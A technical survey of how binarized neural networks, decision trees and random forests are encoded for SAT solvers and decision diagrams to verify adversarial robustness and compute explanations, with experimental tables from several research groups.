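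Batch normalisation introduces decimals, but they affect only C. The sum is always a whole number, so the encoder can round C up without changing the neuron's behaviour. Narodytska and colleagues give an example with two inputs, weights of +1 and −1, and five decimal parameters. The condition is x₁ − x₂ ≥ −1.27, which rounds to x₁ − x₂ ≥ −1. It fails only when x₁ is −1 and x₂ is +1, so the neuron computes "x₁ or not x₂".

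A SAT solver accepts only clauses, which have no counting operation, so the formula must encode the count with helper variables. Narodytska and colleagues use a sequential counter, in which the helper variable r(i, j) is true when at least j of the first i inputs agree with their weights. This is the case if r(i − 1, j) is already true, or if input i agrees with its weight and r(i − 1, j − 1) is true. For example, if the first and third of three inputs agree with their weights, r(1, 1) and r(2, 1) are true, r(2, 2) is false, and r(3, 2) is true because the third input raises the count from one to two.

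The counter for a neuron that needs D agreements among n inputs uses up to nD helper variables. For 784 pixels and D = 392, this is about 307,000. Using seven thresholds per pixel would multiply both n and D by seven, so the counter would grow 49-fold, to about 15 million variables for one neuron.

Even with one threshold, a first layer of 200 such neurons could need 61 million helper variables. The formulas Narodytska and colleagues generated were much smaller, averaging 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses, probably because they covered only images close to a given one. If the permitted change to a pixel cannot move its value across the threshold, its bit is constant, and the encoder can simplify every counter that uses that bit.

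### Robustness of digits on a photographic background

To check an image, the solver searches for an attack, which is a changed version of the image that satisfies four conditions at once: every pixel changes by at most ε, the changed image is still valid, the network computes its output from that image, and the predicted class is wrong.

The tested networks had hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons. For each collection of digits, Narodytska and colleagues drew 200 correctly classified images and gave the solver 300 seconds per image. The bounds were 1, 3 and 5 units of brightness. On digits with a photographic background, their best method gave these results:

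| ε | Proved robust | Attack found | Undecided after 300 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 | 53 | 9 |
| 3 | 21 | 98 | 81 |
| 5 | 4 | 112 | 84 |

At ε = 1, the solver proved 69 per cent of the correctly classified images robust. Since the network classifies 70 per cent of images correctly, this suggests a verifiable accuracy of about 48 per cent for a change that no viewer would notice. At larger bounds, attacks become common and the remaining proofs become harder, so the solver leaves four in ten images undecided.

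The method behind these numbers splits the formula after the first hidden layer. The solver finds a permitted image and the activations it causes in that layer, then checks whether the rest of the network can turn those activations into a wrong answer. If not, it identifies which activations rule out a wrong answer and excludes every other case that shares them. On rotated digits at ε = 1, this reduced the average time for solved images from 57 to 13.5 seconds and raised the number solved from 179 to 197. On plain MNIST it was faster but solved slightly fewer images than a single run on the whole formula. An integer programming solver, a tool that works with inequalities over whole numbers, did worse than both on all three collections.

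### Sharing sums between neurons

Cheng and colleagues describe the network as a digital circuit. Each neuron compares its inputs with its weights, counts the matches and checks whether they make up at least half of the total. Software for chip design then converts the circuit into a formula. This direct translation could not handle networks with thousands of inputs and hidden neurons.

All neurons in a layer receive the same inputs, and with only two possible weights, any two neurons are likely to have the same weight on many of them. The matches between these inputs and their weights need counting only once for both neurons. In an example with three neurons and six inputs, neurons 1 and 2 have equal weights on two inputs, and neurons 2 and 3 have equal weights on the other four. Sharing both partial counts removes six of the eighteen comparisons. Real-valued weights are rarely equal, so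 there would be little to share.

Cheng and colleagues prove that finding even the single most useful shared count is NP-hard, and that approximating it well is also hard. Their program therefore picks shared counts greedily. They tested it, with a 90-minute time limit, by checking whether any input could give two classes, such as "stop" and "priority road", high scores at once. A class's score is the number of agreements in its output neuron, as a share of the maximum.

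| Inputs | Hidden neurons | Both scores at least | Possible? | Separate counts | Shared counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 3 × 100 | 18% | yes | 2 min 16 s | 54 s |
| 784 | 3 × 100 | 60% | yes | timeout | 10 min 50 s |
| 784 | 3 × 100 | 90% | no | 2 min 5 s | 1 min |
| 2,352 | 3 × 500 | 18% | yes | 10 min 28 s | 4 min 9 s |
| 2,352 | 3 × 500 | 60% | unknown | timeout | timeout |
| 2,352 | 3 × 500 | 95% | no | 31 min 25 s | 41 min 9 s |
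| 2,352 | 3 × 1,000 | 18% | yes | out of memory | 9 min 44 s |

Sharing halved most solving times and made the largest network solvable, although it slowed one proof. Difficulty depends on more than the number of inputs. The hardest questions lie near the score at which the answer changes from yes to no. The solver failed on these with 500 neurons per layer, but answered easier questions with 1,000. The questions also cover every possible bit pattern, so an input that satisfies them may look like static rather than a road sign.

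### Training networks that solvers can handle

Changing the network can also shrink the counters. Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture*, trained networks with 784 inputs and 623,000 weights, several times more than in 2018. In their standard form, most of these networks produced formulas too large for the 10-gigabyte memory limit.

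The main remedy was to set small weights to zero during training. If a neuron's weights change from (1, −1, 1) to (1, 0, 0), its output depends on one input and needs no counter. On MNIST, this left only 32,000 non-zero weights, and accuracy fell only from 96.5 to 96.4 per cent. A further change to the training made neurons more likely to keep the same output across the permitted range of inputs, so that the encoder could replace them with constants. With both changes, the average MNIST formula at ε = 5 had 42,000 variables. The tests went up to ε = 20, and in all but one setting the solver decided at least 95 per cent of the problems within 100 seconds.

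A network that is easier to verify is not necessarily more robust. For one sparse MNIST network, the solver found attacks on 13 of 100 images at ε = 5. It found attacks on 43 when the network was also trained for constant neurons.

### Learning a diagram by asking questions

Once built, a decision diagram can answer many questions with little computation, whereas a solver has to start again for each one. *Explaining Classifiers* (Shih, 2019) describes a method by Shih, Darwiche and Choi that learns an ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) from a network without combining the diagrams of individual neurons.

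The program starts with a very small candidate diagram. It converts the candidate and the network into formulas and uses a SAT solver to search for an input on which their outputs differ. If the solver finds one, the program runs the network on further inputs to locate the faulty node, splits that node in two and repeats the search. When the solver proves that no such input exists, the diagram is correct. The number of solver calls is at most the number of nodes in the final diagram, N, but the number of network runs can grow with 6N².

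Shih restricts the solver to images that differ from a chosen image in at most r pixels, so the program does not have to learn the whole function. The diagram may give any output for other images. A diagram for a small r can serve as the starting guess for a larger r.

The test images were handwritten zeros and eights from a postal data set, 16 × 16 pixels in black and white. A fully connected BNN was so hard to compile that Shih reduced its images to 8 × 8 pixels and gave it only five hidden neurons. It still reached 94 per cent accuracy. A convolutional network, in which each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the layer below, used all 256 pixels and reached 97 per cent. Shih trained it with smooth outputs in its hidden units, then replaced them with true/false steps. The next table shows the diagrams for this network around one image of a zero and one of an eight.

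| Pixels that may flip | Images covered | Nodes, zero | Time, zero | Nodes, eight | Time, eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 million | 0 | under 1 s | 0 | under 1 s |
| 4 | 178 million | 12 | 2 s | 64 | 18 s |
| 5 | 9 billion | 220 | 29 s | 573 | 250 s |
| 6 | 378 billion | 1,469 | 450 s | 3,345 | 3,486 s |

A diagram with no test nodes is a constant, which proves that no three flips change the answer. Beyond three flips, each additional flip multiplied the diagram's size several times, and the last run came close to the one-hour time limit. An image of a smiling face, which is neither digit, gave larger diagrams than either digit did, with 3,269 nodes at five flips. The method does not have to list the 2³² or more patterns in these regions individually, but it still covers only a tiny part of the 2²⁵⁶ possible images.

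### Compiling neuron by neuron

Learning by questions largely treats the network as a black box, which *BDD4BNN* (2021) criticises. In *Compiling Neural Networks into Tractable Boolean Circuits*, Choi, Shi and colleagues (2019) use the network's structure instead. They compile each neuron into its own diagram, then follow the network's connections to join the diagrams into one SDD.

Their way of compiling a neuron could take exponential time, which limited it to neurons with dozens of inputs. In 2020, Shi and colleagues replaced it with the method for integer weights, whose diagrams have O(nW) nodes, and handled hundreds of inputs. For a neuron with 256 inputs, the general limit of about 2^(n/2) is 2¹²⁸, or 3.4 × 10³⁸, but if the weights are whole numbers between −9 and 9, nW is at most about 1.2 million. Joining the compiled neurons can still fail, for the reasons given earlier, though this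 is less of a problem in convolutional networks because each neuron has few inputs.

Shi and colleagues used this compiler to compare two convolutional networks trained on the same handwritten digits, again 16 × 16 pixels in black and white. The networks classified about 98 and 97 per cent of the test images correctly. Their SDDs had sizes of only 3,653 and 440, although each represents a decision on all 2²⁵⁶ possible images.

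Shi and colleagues used the diagrams to compute how many pixels have to flip before the predicted digit changes, averaged over every possible image. The average was 11.77 for the more accurate network and 3.62 for the other, although their accuracies differed by only about one percentage point. The most stable image needed 27 flips in the first network and 13 in the second. The averages are exact, but they give equal weight to every pattern of black and white pixels, and nearly all of those patterns look like noise. The averages therefore do not establish that the second network is three times as fragile on actual digits.

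### What a flipped bit stands for

A pixel with one threshold is either dark or light. If the threshold is 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, the values 129 and 250 look the same to the network, while 127 and 129 look different. Robustness measured in flips inherits this distortion, as five pixels are enough to show:

| Brightness | Bit | Smallest change that flips it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 118 |
| 90 | 0 | 38 |
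| 127 | 0 | 1 |
| 129 | 1 | 2 |
| 250 | 1 | 123 |

Suppose one network changes its answer only if the pixels at 127 and 129 both flip, and another only if the pixel at 10 flips. The first network is more robust if robustness is measured in flips, since changing its answer takes two flips rather than one. But changing each pixel's brightness by at most 2 is enough to fool it, while the second network's answer stays the same for any bound up to 117. A proof that no three flips change the answer therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to a faint change across the whole image, which may flip every pixel close to its threshold. The proof does cover some drastic changes, such as turning three black pixels white.

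The verifiers built on SAT solvers avoid this problem if they let the solver set only the bits whose threshold lies within the perturbation bound, like the indicator for 45 in the age example. Narodytska and colleagues described this translation in 2020. Any solution can be translated back into a real image within the bound, because each bit depends on only one pixel.

A diagram could also measure the real distance from a given image to the other class. The usual calculation adds one for every flip along the path. To find the smallest perturbation bound that changes the answer, a program would instead give each flip the value in the last column of the table and keep the largest value along the path. This takes no longer than counting flips. However, it needs the original grey image, so it can't be used for an average over all black-and-white patterns, which have no grey values.

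The position of the threshold decides which pixels are easy to flip, but none of the three groups examined its effect or reports a second threshold for comparison. Cheng's group and Shih's group do not give the value they used. In the networks of Narodytska and colleagues, the threshold followed from training, which can put it very close to a pixel's usual value. The border pixels of plain MNIST digits are black in nearly every image, so μ and σ are close to zero and the formula μ − γσ/α places the threshold next to black, where a change of one unit can flip the bit. This may partly explain why digits with a photographic background, whose border pixels vary, were the hardest to attack. Experiments with finer inputs came later.

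### Counts and explanations

In return, the diagrams give exact answers to questions that a single satisfiability check cannot settle. In Shih's experiment, the network classifies both the zero and the eight correctly after any three flips, but four flips can make it misclassify either one. A solver would return the same distance for both, with one misclassified image for each as evidence. The diagrams also give the total number of misclassified images within six flips. Around the zero, the network misclassifies 20,413,779 of 377,519,940,289 images, or 0.005 per cent. Around the eight, it misclassifies 181,664,350, nearly nine times as many. Counting these with a solver, one solution at a time, would take millions of calls.

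Shih used the same diagrams to explain classifications, by finding a set of pixels that guarantees the result and from which no pixel can be removed without losing that guarantee. For the image of a zero, 12 of the 256 pixels are enough. If they keep their values, the network classifies every image within six flips of the original as a zero, whichever of the other 244 pixels change. The image of an eight needs 19 pixels.

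In *Compiling Neural Network Classifiers into Boolean Circuits for Efficient Shap-Score Computation*, Bertossi and León extend the argument to Shap scores, a widely used type of explanation that measures how much each feature contributed to a decision. Computing a feature's score involves averaging the network's output over many combinations of the other features. They compiled a binary network into a circuit that supports fast counting, and obtained the scores far faster than by running the network repeatedly.

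Approximate counting is an alternative for larger networks. In 2020, Narodytska and colleagues used it to estimate what share of the permitted inputs fool a network with 784 input pixels. With a limit of 600 seconds, they obtained estimates for about 80 per cent of the images known to have an attack. At ε = 5, the estimates ranged from 4 to 17 per cent, depending on the data set and the training. These are shares of bit patterns rather than of grey images, because the count gives both values of a bit equal weight even when they cover different numbers of grey levels. For example, when ε = 5, a pixel of brightness 103 with its threshold at 105 may take seven values below the threshold and four at or above it.

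## Encoding a feature that has several levels, 2020

Once a feature has two or more thresholds, some combinations of its indicator values are impossible, and an encoding that suits one task can give wrong results in another. Choi and colleagues worked out where this happens for decision trees and for random forests, which classify an input by a vote among many trees.

### Exact thresholds from a decision tree

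Their example is the tree from the first section, which compares X with 2 and 6 and Y with −7. Its infinitely many inputs fall into six cells:

| | X < 2 | 2 ≤ X < 6 | X ≥ 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y < −7 | negative | positive | negative |
| Y ≥ −7 | positive | positive | negative |

Binarisation loses nothing because the tree makes no other comparisons, and the same holds for a forest. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, collect all the thresholds that the trees apply to a feature, sort them, and introduce one Boolean variable for each interval between them. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, mentions forests in which a single feature has thousands of levels.

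A neuron that receives raw numbers usually has no such exact thresholds, because its boundary can run diagonally through the cells, as with x + y ≥ 1. One exception is a first layer in which each neuron reads one feature and outputs one of two values. For models without built-in thresholds, a program has to try out values to find how far a feature can move before the class changes. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) does this in steps of a chosen size δ. With a linear search, the number of solver calls grows with the distance covered divided by δ. For a tree, the program only has to try the tree's finitely many intervals.

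### Explanations that name several levels

Explaining a decision is the task that exposes the differences between codes. An explanation here is a set of conditions that the input meets and that guarantee the decision regardless of the rest of the input. Darwiche shows an image of a handwritten zero for which three white pixels out of 256 are enough, because the network classifies every image with those three pixels white as a zero.

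In logic, a term is a conjunction with at most one condition per feature. A term is an implicant of a function if the function is true whenever the term is, and a prime implicant if no weaker term is also an implicant. The explanations of a positive decision are the prime implicants that the input satisfies. For a negative decision, they are the prime implicants of the function's negation that the input satisfies.

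With true/false features, the only way to weaken a term is to drop a condition. A neuron that outputs 1 when at least two of "A", "B" and "not C" hold has the prime implicants "A and B", "A and not C" and "B and not C". If A, B and C are all true, only "A and B" explains the output.

When a feature has several levels, a program can also weaken a condition on it by allowing more levels. For example, the tree classifies the input X = 3, Y = 12 as positive. One explanation is "X is between 2 and 6". Another is "X is below 6 and Y is at least −7", which allows more values of X but restricts Y. For the negative input X = 10, Y = −20, the explanations are "X is at least 6" and "X is below 2 or at least 6, and Y is below −7". The second of these allows two levels of X that are not adjacent.

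Explanations can be more useful when a condition may name several levels of a feature. Darwiche describes a tree that splits age at 18 and 40 and body mass index (BMI) at 25, 27 and 30. Its output is yes for a person aged 42 with a BMI of 28. If a condition may name only the person's own level, the sole explanation is "aged 40 or over, with a BMI from 27 to 30", which repeats the input. If a condition may name several levels, two better explanations are "18 or over with a BMI of at least 27" and "40 or over with a BMI of at least 25".

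The gain extends to questions about how to reverse a decision. In an example from *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (Ji and Darwiche, 2023), a classifier judges a patient susceptible to a disease. The patient is overweight, has blood type A and is aged 55 or over. An analysis restricted to single levels shows that changing both weight and blood type can reverse the judgement. There are six ways to change both, but some don't reverse it. Normal weight with type O does, for example, but underweight with type AB does not. When conditions may name several levels, the analysis yields "overweight, or blood type A, B or AB", and any change that violates this condition reverses the judgement.

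Researchers disagree about which of these explanations to keep. Ji and Darwiche discard an explanation if another one uses only some of its features. That would remove both two-feature explanations of the X and Y tree, since a condition on X alone is enough in each case. Choi and colleagues keep them. Under both definitions, a condition may specify any set of levels, and the code must be able to express it.

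### Three codes for four age levels

Choi and colleagues compare thermometer, one-hot and highest-bit encoding. Highest-bit encoding uses the same three age indicators as thermometer encoding, a₃₀, a₄₅ and a₆₀, but only the highest true indicator counts. The setting 101, which is invalid in thermometer encoding, therefore means "60 and over". Every setting has a meaning, so the code needs no validity constraint. The small staircase diagram followed the same rule, stopping at the first true indicator from the top.

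The test case is the condition "under 30 or 45 to 60", which names the first and third levels. Four levels allow 14 such conditions, excluding those that name no level or all four. The last row of the table shows how many of these 14 each code can express as a single conjunction, including conjunctions that also admit invalid settings.

| | Thermometer | Highest-bit | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean variables | 3 | 3 | 4 |
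| Possible settings | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Settings that describe an age | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Validity constraint | each indicator implies the ones below it | none | exactly one variable is true |
| Codes for "under 30 or 45 to 60" | 000, 110 | 000, 010, 110 | 1000, 0010 |
| The same as one conjunction | impossible | impossible | not "30 to 45" and not "60 and over" |
| Conditions expressible, out of 14 | 9 | 6 | 14 |

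A conjunction fixes some bits and leaves the others free. In thermometer encoding, 000 (under 30) and 110 (45 to 60) differ in their first two bits, so a conjunction that matches both must leave those bits free, and it then also matches 100 (30 to 45). A conjunction of thermometer bits can therefore express only an unbroken range of levels. A program that computes prime implicants from this encoding finds "under 30" and "45 to 60" separately, but never the weaker condition "under 30 or 45 to 60".

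Highest-bit encoding distorts the result instead. Its formula for the test case has two prime implicants. The first, "a₄₅ and not a₆₀", means 45 to 60 and is again too narrow. The second, "not a₃₀ and not a₆₀", admits 000, which is the only code for "under 30", and 010, which is one of the two codes for "45 to 60". Because it leaves out the other code for "45 to 60", the second implicant doesn't correspond to any set of ages.

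Networks can produce conditions with gaps too. Suppose a neuron weights the bits of the thermometer code for age by −1, +1 and −1 and outputs 1 when the sum is at least 0. The four levels give the sums 0, −1, 0 and −1, so the neuron outputs 1 exactly for people under 30 or from 45 to 60. If raising a feature's level can only push the decision in one direction, such gaps do not occur, and thermometer encoding can express every explanation.

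### Using one-hot encoding for explanations

One-hot encoding keeps all explanations only if a program departs from usual practice in two ways. Programs usually state a level by asserting its variable, and a conjunction of such assertions can name only one level per feature. Choi and colleagues instead list the levels that a condition rules out. They prove that each term over the original features then corresponds to exactly one conjunction of negated variables, and that weaker terms correspond to weaker conjunctions.

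The other departure concerns the validity constraint V, which requires exactly one variable per feature to be true. Suppose features X and Y have three levels each, and a function is true when X or Y is at its first level. The function is then true for five of the nine combinations of levels. If F is the encoded function, a verifier normally works with "V and F", which is true only for the codes of those five combinations.

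The formula "V and F" does not produce useful explanations. "X is at level 1" ought to be an explanation, but it does not fix Y's three variables, which could take an invalid setting and make V false. A term has to fix all six variables to guarantee V. The formula's only prime implicants are therefore the five complete inputs, so every explanation would repeat the whole input.

The remedy is to compute the prime implicants of "V implies F", which is true for every invalid setting. "X is at level 1" is now an implicant, whatever values Y's variables take. The formula also has useless prime implicants, such as one that puts X at levels 2 and 3 at once. The program keeps only those that consist of negated variables and are consistent with V. Choi and colleagues prove that these are exactly the prime implicants of the original function. The proof does not require the function to come from a tree,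 so it also applies to a network trained on the levels.

Some programs avoid the problem by testing features with a SAT solver instead of computing prime implicants from the formula itself. They fix every feature at its level in the given input, then release the features one at a time. After each release, the solver checks whether the class can change. If it can, the program fixes the feature at its original level again. Each check is a satisfiability question, for which "V and F" is the right form. XPlainer, the system in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019), finds explanations through such consistency tests, and Choi and colleagues confirm that the usual one-hot encoding is sound for this method.

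Izza and Marques-Silva used solver calls of this kind on forests of 100 trees for 32 data sets. For all but three data sets, an explanation took less than a second on average. One of those three had 64 features and ten classes. Its formula had 36,708 variables and 70,224 clauses, and an explanation took 2.8 seconds. These explanations either fix a feature at its level in the input or leave it free. Widening a condition to several levels, as *Delivering Inflated Explanations* does, takes additional solver calls, which increase with the number of levels.

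### Counting real inputs

Counting places yet another demand on the code. For the function of X and Y, the six Boolean variables have 64 settings, of which only nine are valid. A program that counts the wrong formula gets a very different share of positive inputs:

| Formula | Settings that make it true | Apparent share of positive inputs |
|---|---|---|
| F alone | 28 of 64 | 44% |
| V implies F | 60 of 64 | 94% |
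| V and F | 5 of 9 valid ones | 56% |

Only the last row gives the correct number of cells. The form that works for explanations gives the worst result, because it counts all 55 invalid settings as positive. Highest-bit encoding has no invalid settings, but its levels have unequal numbers of codes. The four age levels have one, one, two and four codes, so a plain count gives half the total weight to people of 60 and over. With eight levels, the highest level still has half the codes, 64 of 128.

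Even when the cells are counted correctly, the share of cells that are positive can differ from the share of inputs that are positive. The tree with thresholds at 2, 6 and −7 is positive in three of six cells, or 50 per cent. If X is spread evenly from 0 to 10 and Y from −10 to 10, the positive cells cover 57 per cent of the area. The count also depends on thresholds that have no effect on the decision. Adding one at X = 4 splits the middle column in two and makes five of eight cells positive, or 62.5 per cent, although the tree still classifies every input as before.

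Weights correct this. In one-hot encoding, a variable can have its level's probability as its weight when true and 1 when false. Multiplying the weights in a valid code then gives the probability of the cell. In highest-bit encoding, weights can remove the bias towards the upper levels without any constraint. For four equally likely age levels, a₆₀ is true with weight 1/4, a₄₅ with weight 1/3 and a₃₀ with weight 1/2. The level "45 to 60" requires a₆₀ to be false and a₄₅ to be true, so its probability is 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4.

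Multiplying weights across features assumes the features are independent. Age and income usually are not, so such a weighted count can still be far from the share of real people.

The choice of weights matters most when a program compares the count with a fixed limit. In *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023) shorten explanations by requiring only that the decision stay the same for, say, 70 per cent of the inputs that meet the explanation's conditions. They give every combination of values the same weight. In their example, a small tree with three features, fixing one feature preserves the decision in 14 of 20 combinations, which is exactly 70 per cent, so any extra weight on the six exceptions would disqualify the explanation.

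They also estimate shares by running the classifier on random inputs, which requires no Boolean code. By their formula, 738 samples are enough to get within five percentage points of the true share with 95 per cent confidence. They draw the samples evenly from all combinations. Drawing them from real data would account for values that are not equally likely and features that depend on each other, but it would give an estimate rather than an exact count.

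Izza and colleagues tested approximate counting on BNNs that tell two handwritten digits apart. To distinguish 0 from 8, a guaranteed explanation needed 29 pixels on average, and one with 99 per cent reliability needed ten. Relaxing the guarantee raised the average time from half a second to almost six minutes, and 11 of 100 runs exceeded the time limit. The pixels were black or white, so the experiment did not test features with several levels.

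### Keeping the levels in the circuit

A program can avoid choosing a code by keeping many-valued features in the diagram or circuit, as Darwiche recommends. A diagram node then has an exit for each level or group of levels, and a circuit input can be a statement such as "under 30 or 45 to 60". Every combination of levels is a real cell, so there are no invalid settings to exclude from a count and no meaningless prime implicants to filter out. Levels of unequal width or probability still need weights. The main drawback is that ordinary SAT solvers and OBDD programs accept only Boolean variables, so many-valued features require their own algorithms.

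*Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) provides such algorithms for forests. Its program first turns each tree into a circuit that is true when the tree votes for a given class. To count the votes, it connects these circuits to a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparators that each put two values in order. For true/false values, the larger of two is their "or" and the smaller is their "and". With eight trees, the network's fourth output is true exactly when at least four of them voted for the class. For more than two classes, the program compares the votes for each pair of classes in a similar way. The circuit has no helper variables, unlike the formulas that forest explainers give to SAT solvers.

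These circuits are small. One forest for detecting forged banknotes has four features and 100 trees, with 948 comparisons in total. If all the thresholds differ, each feature has about 237 on average, which gives about three billion cells, but the circuits for both classes have only 5,887 nodes in total. Across 19 data sets, building the circuits took at most 7.1 seconds. On 15 of them, the circuits were smaller than the algebraic decision diagrams (which allow more than two possible results) from an earlier study of forests with the same number of trees and the same depth. For a forest that classifies image segments, the circuits had 8,734 nodes, compared with 9.2 million for the decision diagrams. With 1,000 trees, the largest set of circuits had 3.8 million nodes and took 324 seconds to build.

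A small circuit does not make explanations cheap, however. The two sides of an "or" may depend on the same features, which prevents the program from computing explanations in linear time. Ji and Darwiche therefore build a second representation out of decision graphs. A path in these graphs may test a feature repeatedly, but each later test may list only levels that the earlier ones left open. This conversion can be very expensive, as the averages per class show:

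| Data set | Features | Trees | Circuit nodes | Decision graph nodes | Time for the graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 100 | 8,851 | 119 | 4 s |
| banknote | 4 | 100 | 3,080 | 1,783 | 14 s |
| shuttle | 9 | 50 | 9,987 | 29,637 | 126 s |
| ring | 20 | 25 | 322 | 206,401 | 512 s |
| wine | 13 | 25 | 1,576 | 2,560,011 | 3,155 s |

With four features, the graphs are smaller than the circuits even for 100 trees, but with 13 or 20 features, 25 trees are enough to make the graphs hundreds of times larger than the circuits. Keeping the levels intact removes the invalid settings, but it doesn't prevent the growth from combining many functions of the same features.

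Once the graphs exist, the program can list all single-level explanations of a decision in under a second on average for 15 of the 19 data sets. For radar data with 34 features it took 77 seconds, partly because a decision had 761 explanations on average. The graphs also show how many features have to change to reverse a decision, and the average was below two on every data set. This count ignores the size of each change, so it can't replace a perturbation bound.

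All these sizes and times come from forests whose trees have at most four comparisons on any path. A neuron in a fully connected network depends on every feature, so its function is usually harder to represent than a single tree's. The network compilation method in Darwiche's overview still requires true/false inputs and neurons that output 0 or 1.

Parts of the many-valued approach would transfer to a network trained on levels. Chan and Darwiche's size limit for a single neuron already covers features with several levels, and a sorting network can count the inputs of a BNN neuron as it counts the votes of trees. But a forest counts votes only once, after the trees have been evaluated, whereas a network with several layers counts again in every layer. The computationally demanding conversion into decision graphs would have to handle all of these counts together, and the experiments on forests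 don't show how much computation that would take.

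## Choosing the spacing of thresholds, 2020 to 2023

The SAT-based verifiers described so far gave each grey pixel a single threshold. In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) allowed several levels per pixel but created Boolean variables only for the thresholds that an attack could cross. Their system, EEV, produced the first exact robustness results for convolutional BNNs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

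### Rounding pixels to a grid

EEV rounds every input before the network receives it. Brightness x runs from 0 to 1, and the network gets the nearest multiple of the input quantisation step s:

rounded x = s × round(x/s).

The thresholds lie halfway between neighbouring multiples of s, at 0.5s, 1.5s, 2.5s and so on. If s = 0.1, there are eleven levels, and a pixel of brightness 0.43 enters the network as 0.4. If s = 1/255, the levels are those of an ordinary 8-bit image.

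The formula needs only the whole number v = round(x/s), because the encoder can move the factor s into the constants of the first layer. In a robustness check, x may lie anywhere from x₀ − ε to x₀ + ε, where x₀ is the pixel's original brightness. This limits v to the whole numbers from some a to some b. The encoder writes

v = a + t₁ + t₂ + … + t_(b−a),

where each t is a Boolean variable that counts as 1 when true. The thermometer validity constraint gives each value of v exactly one code. Without it, a solver could waste time on several codes for the same brightness.

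This is thermometer encoding, restricted to the levels the perturbed pixel can reach. With s = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the pixel of brightness 0.43 can take any value from 0.33 to 0.53. Only the thresholds 0.35 and 0.45 lie in this range, so v = 3 + t₁ + t₂. The other eight thresholds need no variables. Each t adds the same amount to the pixel's value, so a first-layer neuron with weights of +1 and −1 still computes a cardinality constraint.

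### The step and the perturbation bound

A pixel has one variable for each threshold in an interval of length 2ε. If the distance s between neighbouring thresholds is greater than 2ε, the interval can contain at most one of them, so the pixel has at most one free variable, however many levels the grid has. If s is smaller, the pixel has roughly 2ε/s variables. If s equals 2ε, both ends of the interval can fall on thresholds, which is a reason to choose a slightly larger s. Jia and Rinard used s = 0.61 for MNIST, where their largest ε was 0.3, and s = 0.064 for CIFAR-10, where it was 8/255.

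| Images and bound | Step s | Levels | Free variables per input, at most | Per image, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 0.61 | 3 | 1 | 784 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 1/255 | 256 | about 153 | about 120,000 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 0.064 | 17 | 1 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 1/255 | 256 | 16 | 49,152 |

Most MNIST images need fewer than 784 variables, because the black background adds none. With s = 0.61, the thresholds are 0.305 and 0.915. Brightness cannot fall below 0, so a black pixel can vary only between 0 and 0.3, just below the first threshold.

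White pixels change level more easily than black ones. Dimming a white pixel by 0.085, or about 22 units on the 8-bit scale, takes it below the threshold at 0.915, and the network then receives 0.61 instead of 1.22. A single threshold at 0.5 would have kept black and white pixels at their levels for any ε below 0.5. The regular grid happens to put a threshold close to the brightness of the pen strokes, and Jia and Rinard do not report testing other positions.

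They argue that a robust network should not need distinctions finer than the perturbation bound, because changes within that bound should not affect its answer. Rounding with s = 2ε moves a pixel by at most ε, so a network that is robust at an image classifies the rounded image the same way.

This reasoning applies to ordinary accuracy, but it does not guarantee that the network stays robust after rounding, because the changes made by the attack and the rounding can add up. For example, with ε = 0.3 and s = 0.61, a pixel of brightness 0.01 normally rounds to 0. An attacker can raise it to 0.31, which rounds to 0.61, so the network receives a change about twice as large as the attacker made. The network has to learn to withstand such jumps by training on rounded images.

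### How much accuracy a coarse grid costs

Jia and Rinard say that trying a few different values of the step s made no noticeable difference to test accuracy, but they give no figures. They report one comparison with binary inputs, in which a fully connected BNN with s = 0.1 and 18,000 non-zero parameters classified 97.14 per cent of MNIST test images correctly. Narodytska and colleagues had reached 95.2 per cent with the same layer sizes, 20,000 non-zero parameters and one bit per pixel.

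The two networks also differed because Jia and Rinard used a new method for removing weights and added batch normalisation to the last layer. On CIFAR-10, leaving out that normalisation lowered the accuracy of one of their networks from 55.2 to 52.0 per cent, a larger difference than the one between the two MNIST networks. The finer input may have helped, but this comparison can't show how much.

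*Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018), a study of defences against attacks, provides a better test. It rounded the inputs of the same networks to different numbers of evenly spaced levels, then continued training the networks on the rounded images. The networks had real-valued weights and activations. The table gives the percentage of unattacked test images classified correctly. The last row is for the original networks without extra rounding, and the last column is for networks trained on attacked images with ε = 8/255.

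| Levels per channel | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10, trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.1 | 86.4 | 80.4 | 68.7 | 78.4 |
| 8 | – | – | 92.3 | 95.4 | 87.2 |
| 16 | – | – | 94.2 | 97.2 | 87.7 |
| 32 | – | – | 94.8 | 97.4 | 87.6 |
| 256 | 99.2 | 91.2 | 95.0 | 97.4 | 87.3 |

One threshold is enough for handwritten digits, but it lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points on clothing, 15 on photographs and 29 on traffic signs. Seven thresholds recover most of the loss on the last two. Sixteen levels correspond to a step of 1/15, or 0.067, close to the 0.064 that EEV uses for CIFAR-10. At this step, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network lost less than one point and the network trained on attacks lost nothing. This supports choosing s slightly above 2ε for real-valued networks, though BNNs might react differently.

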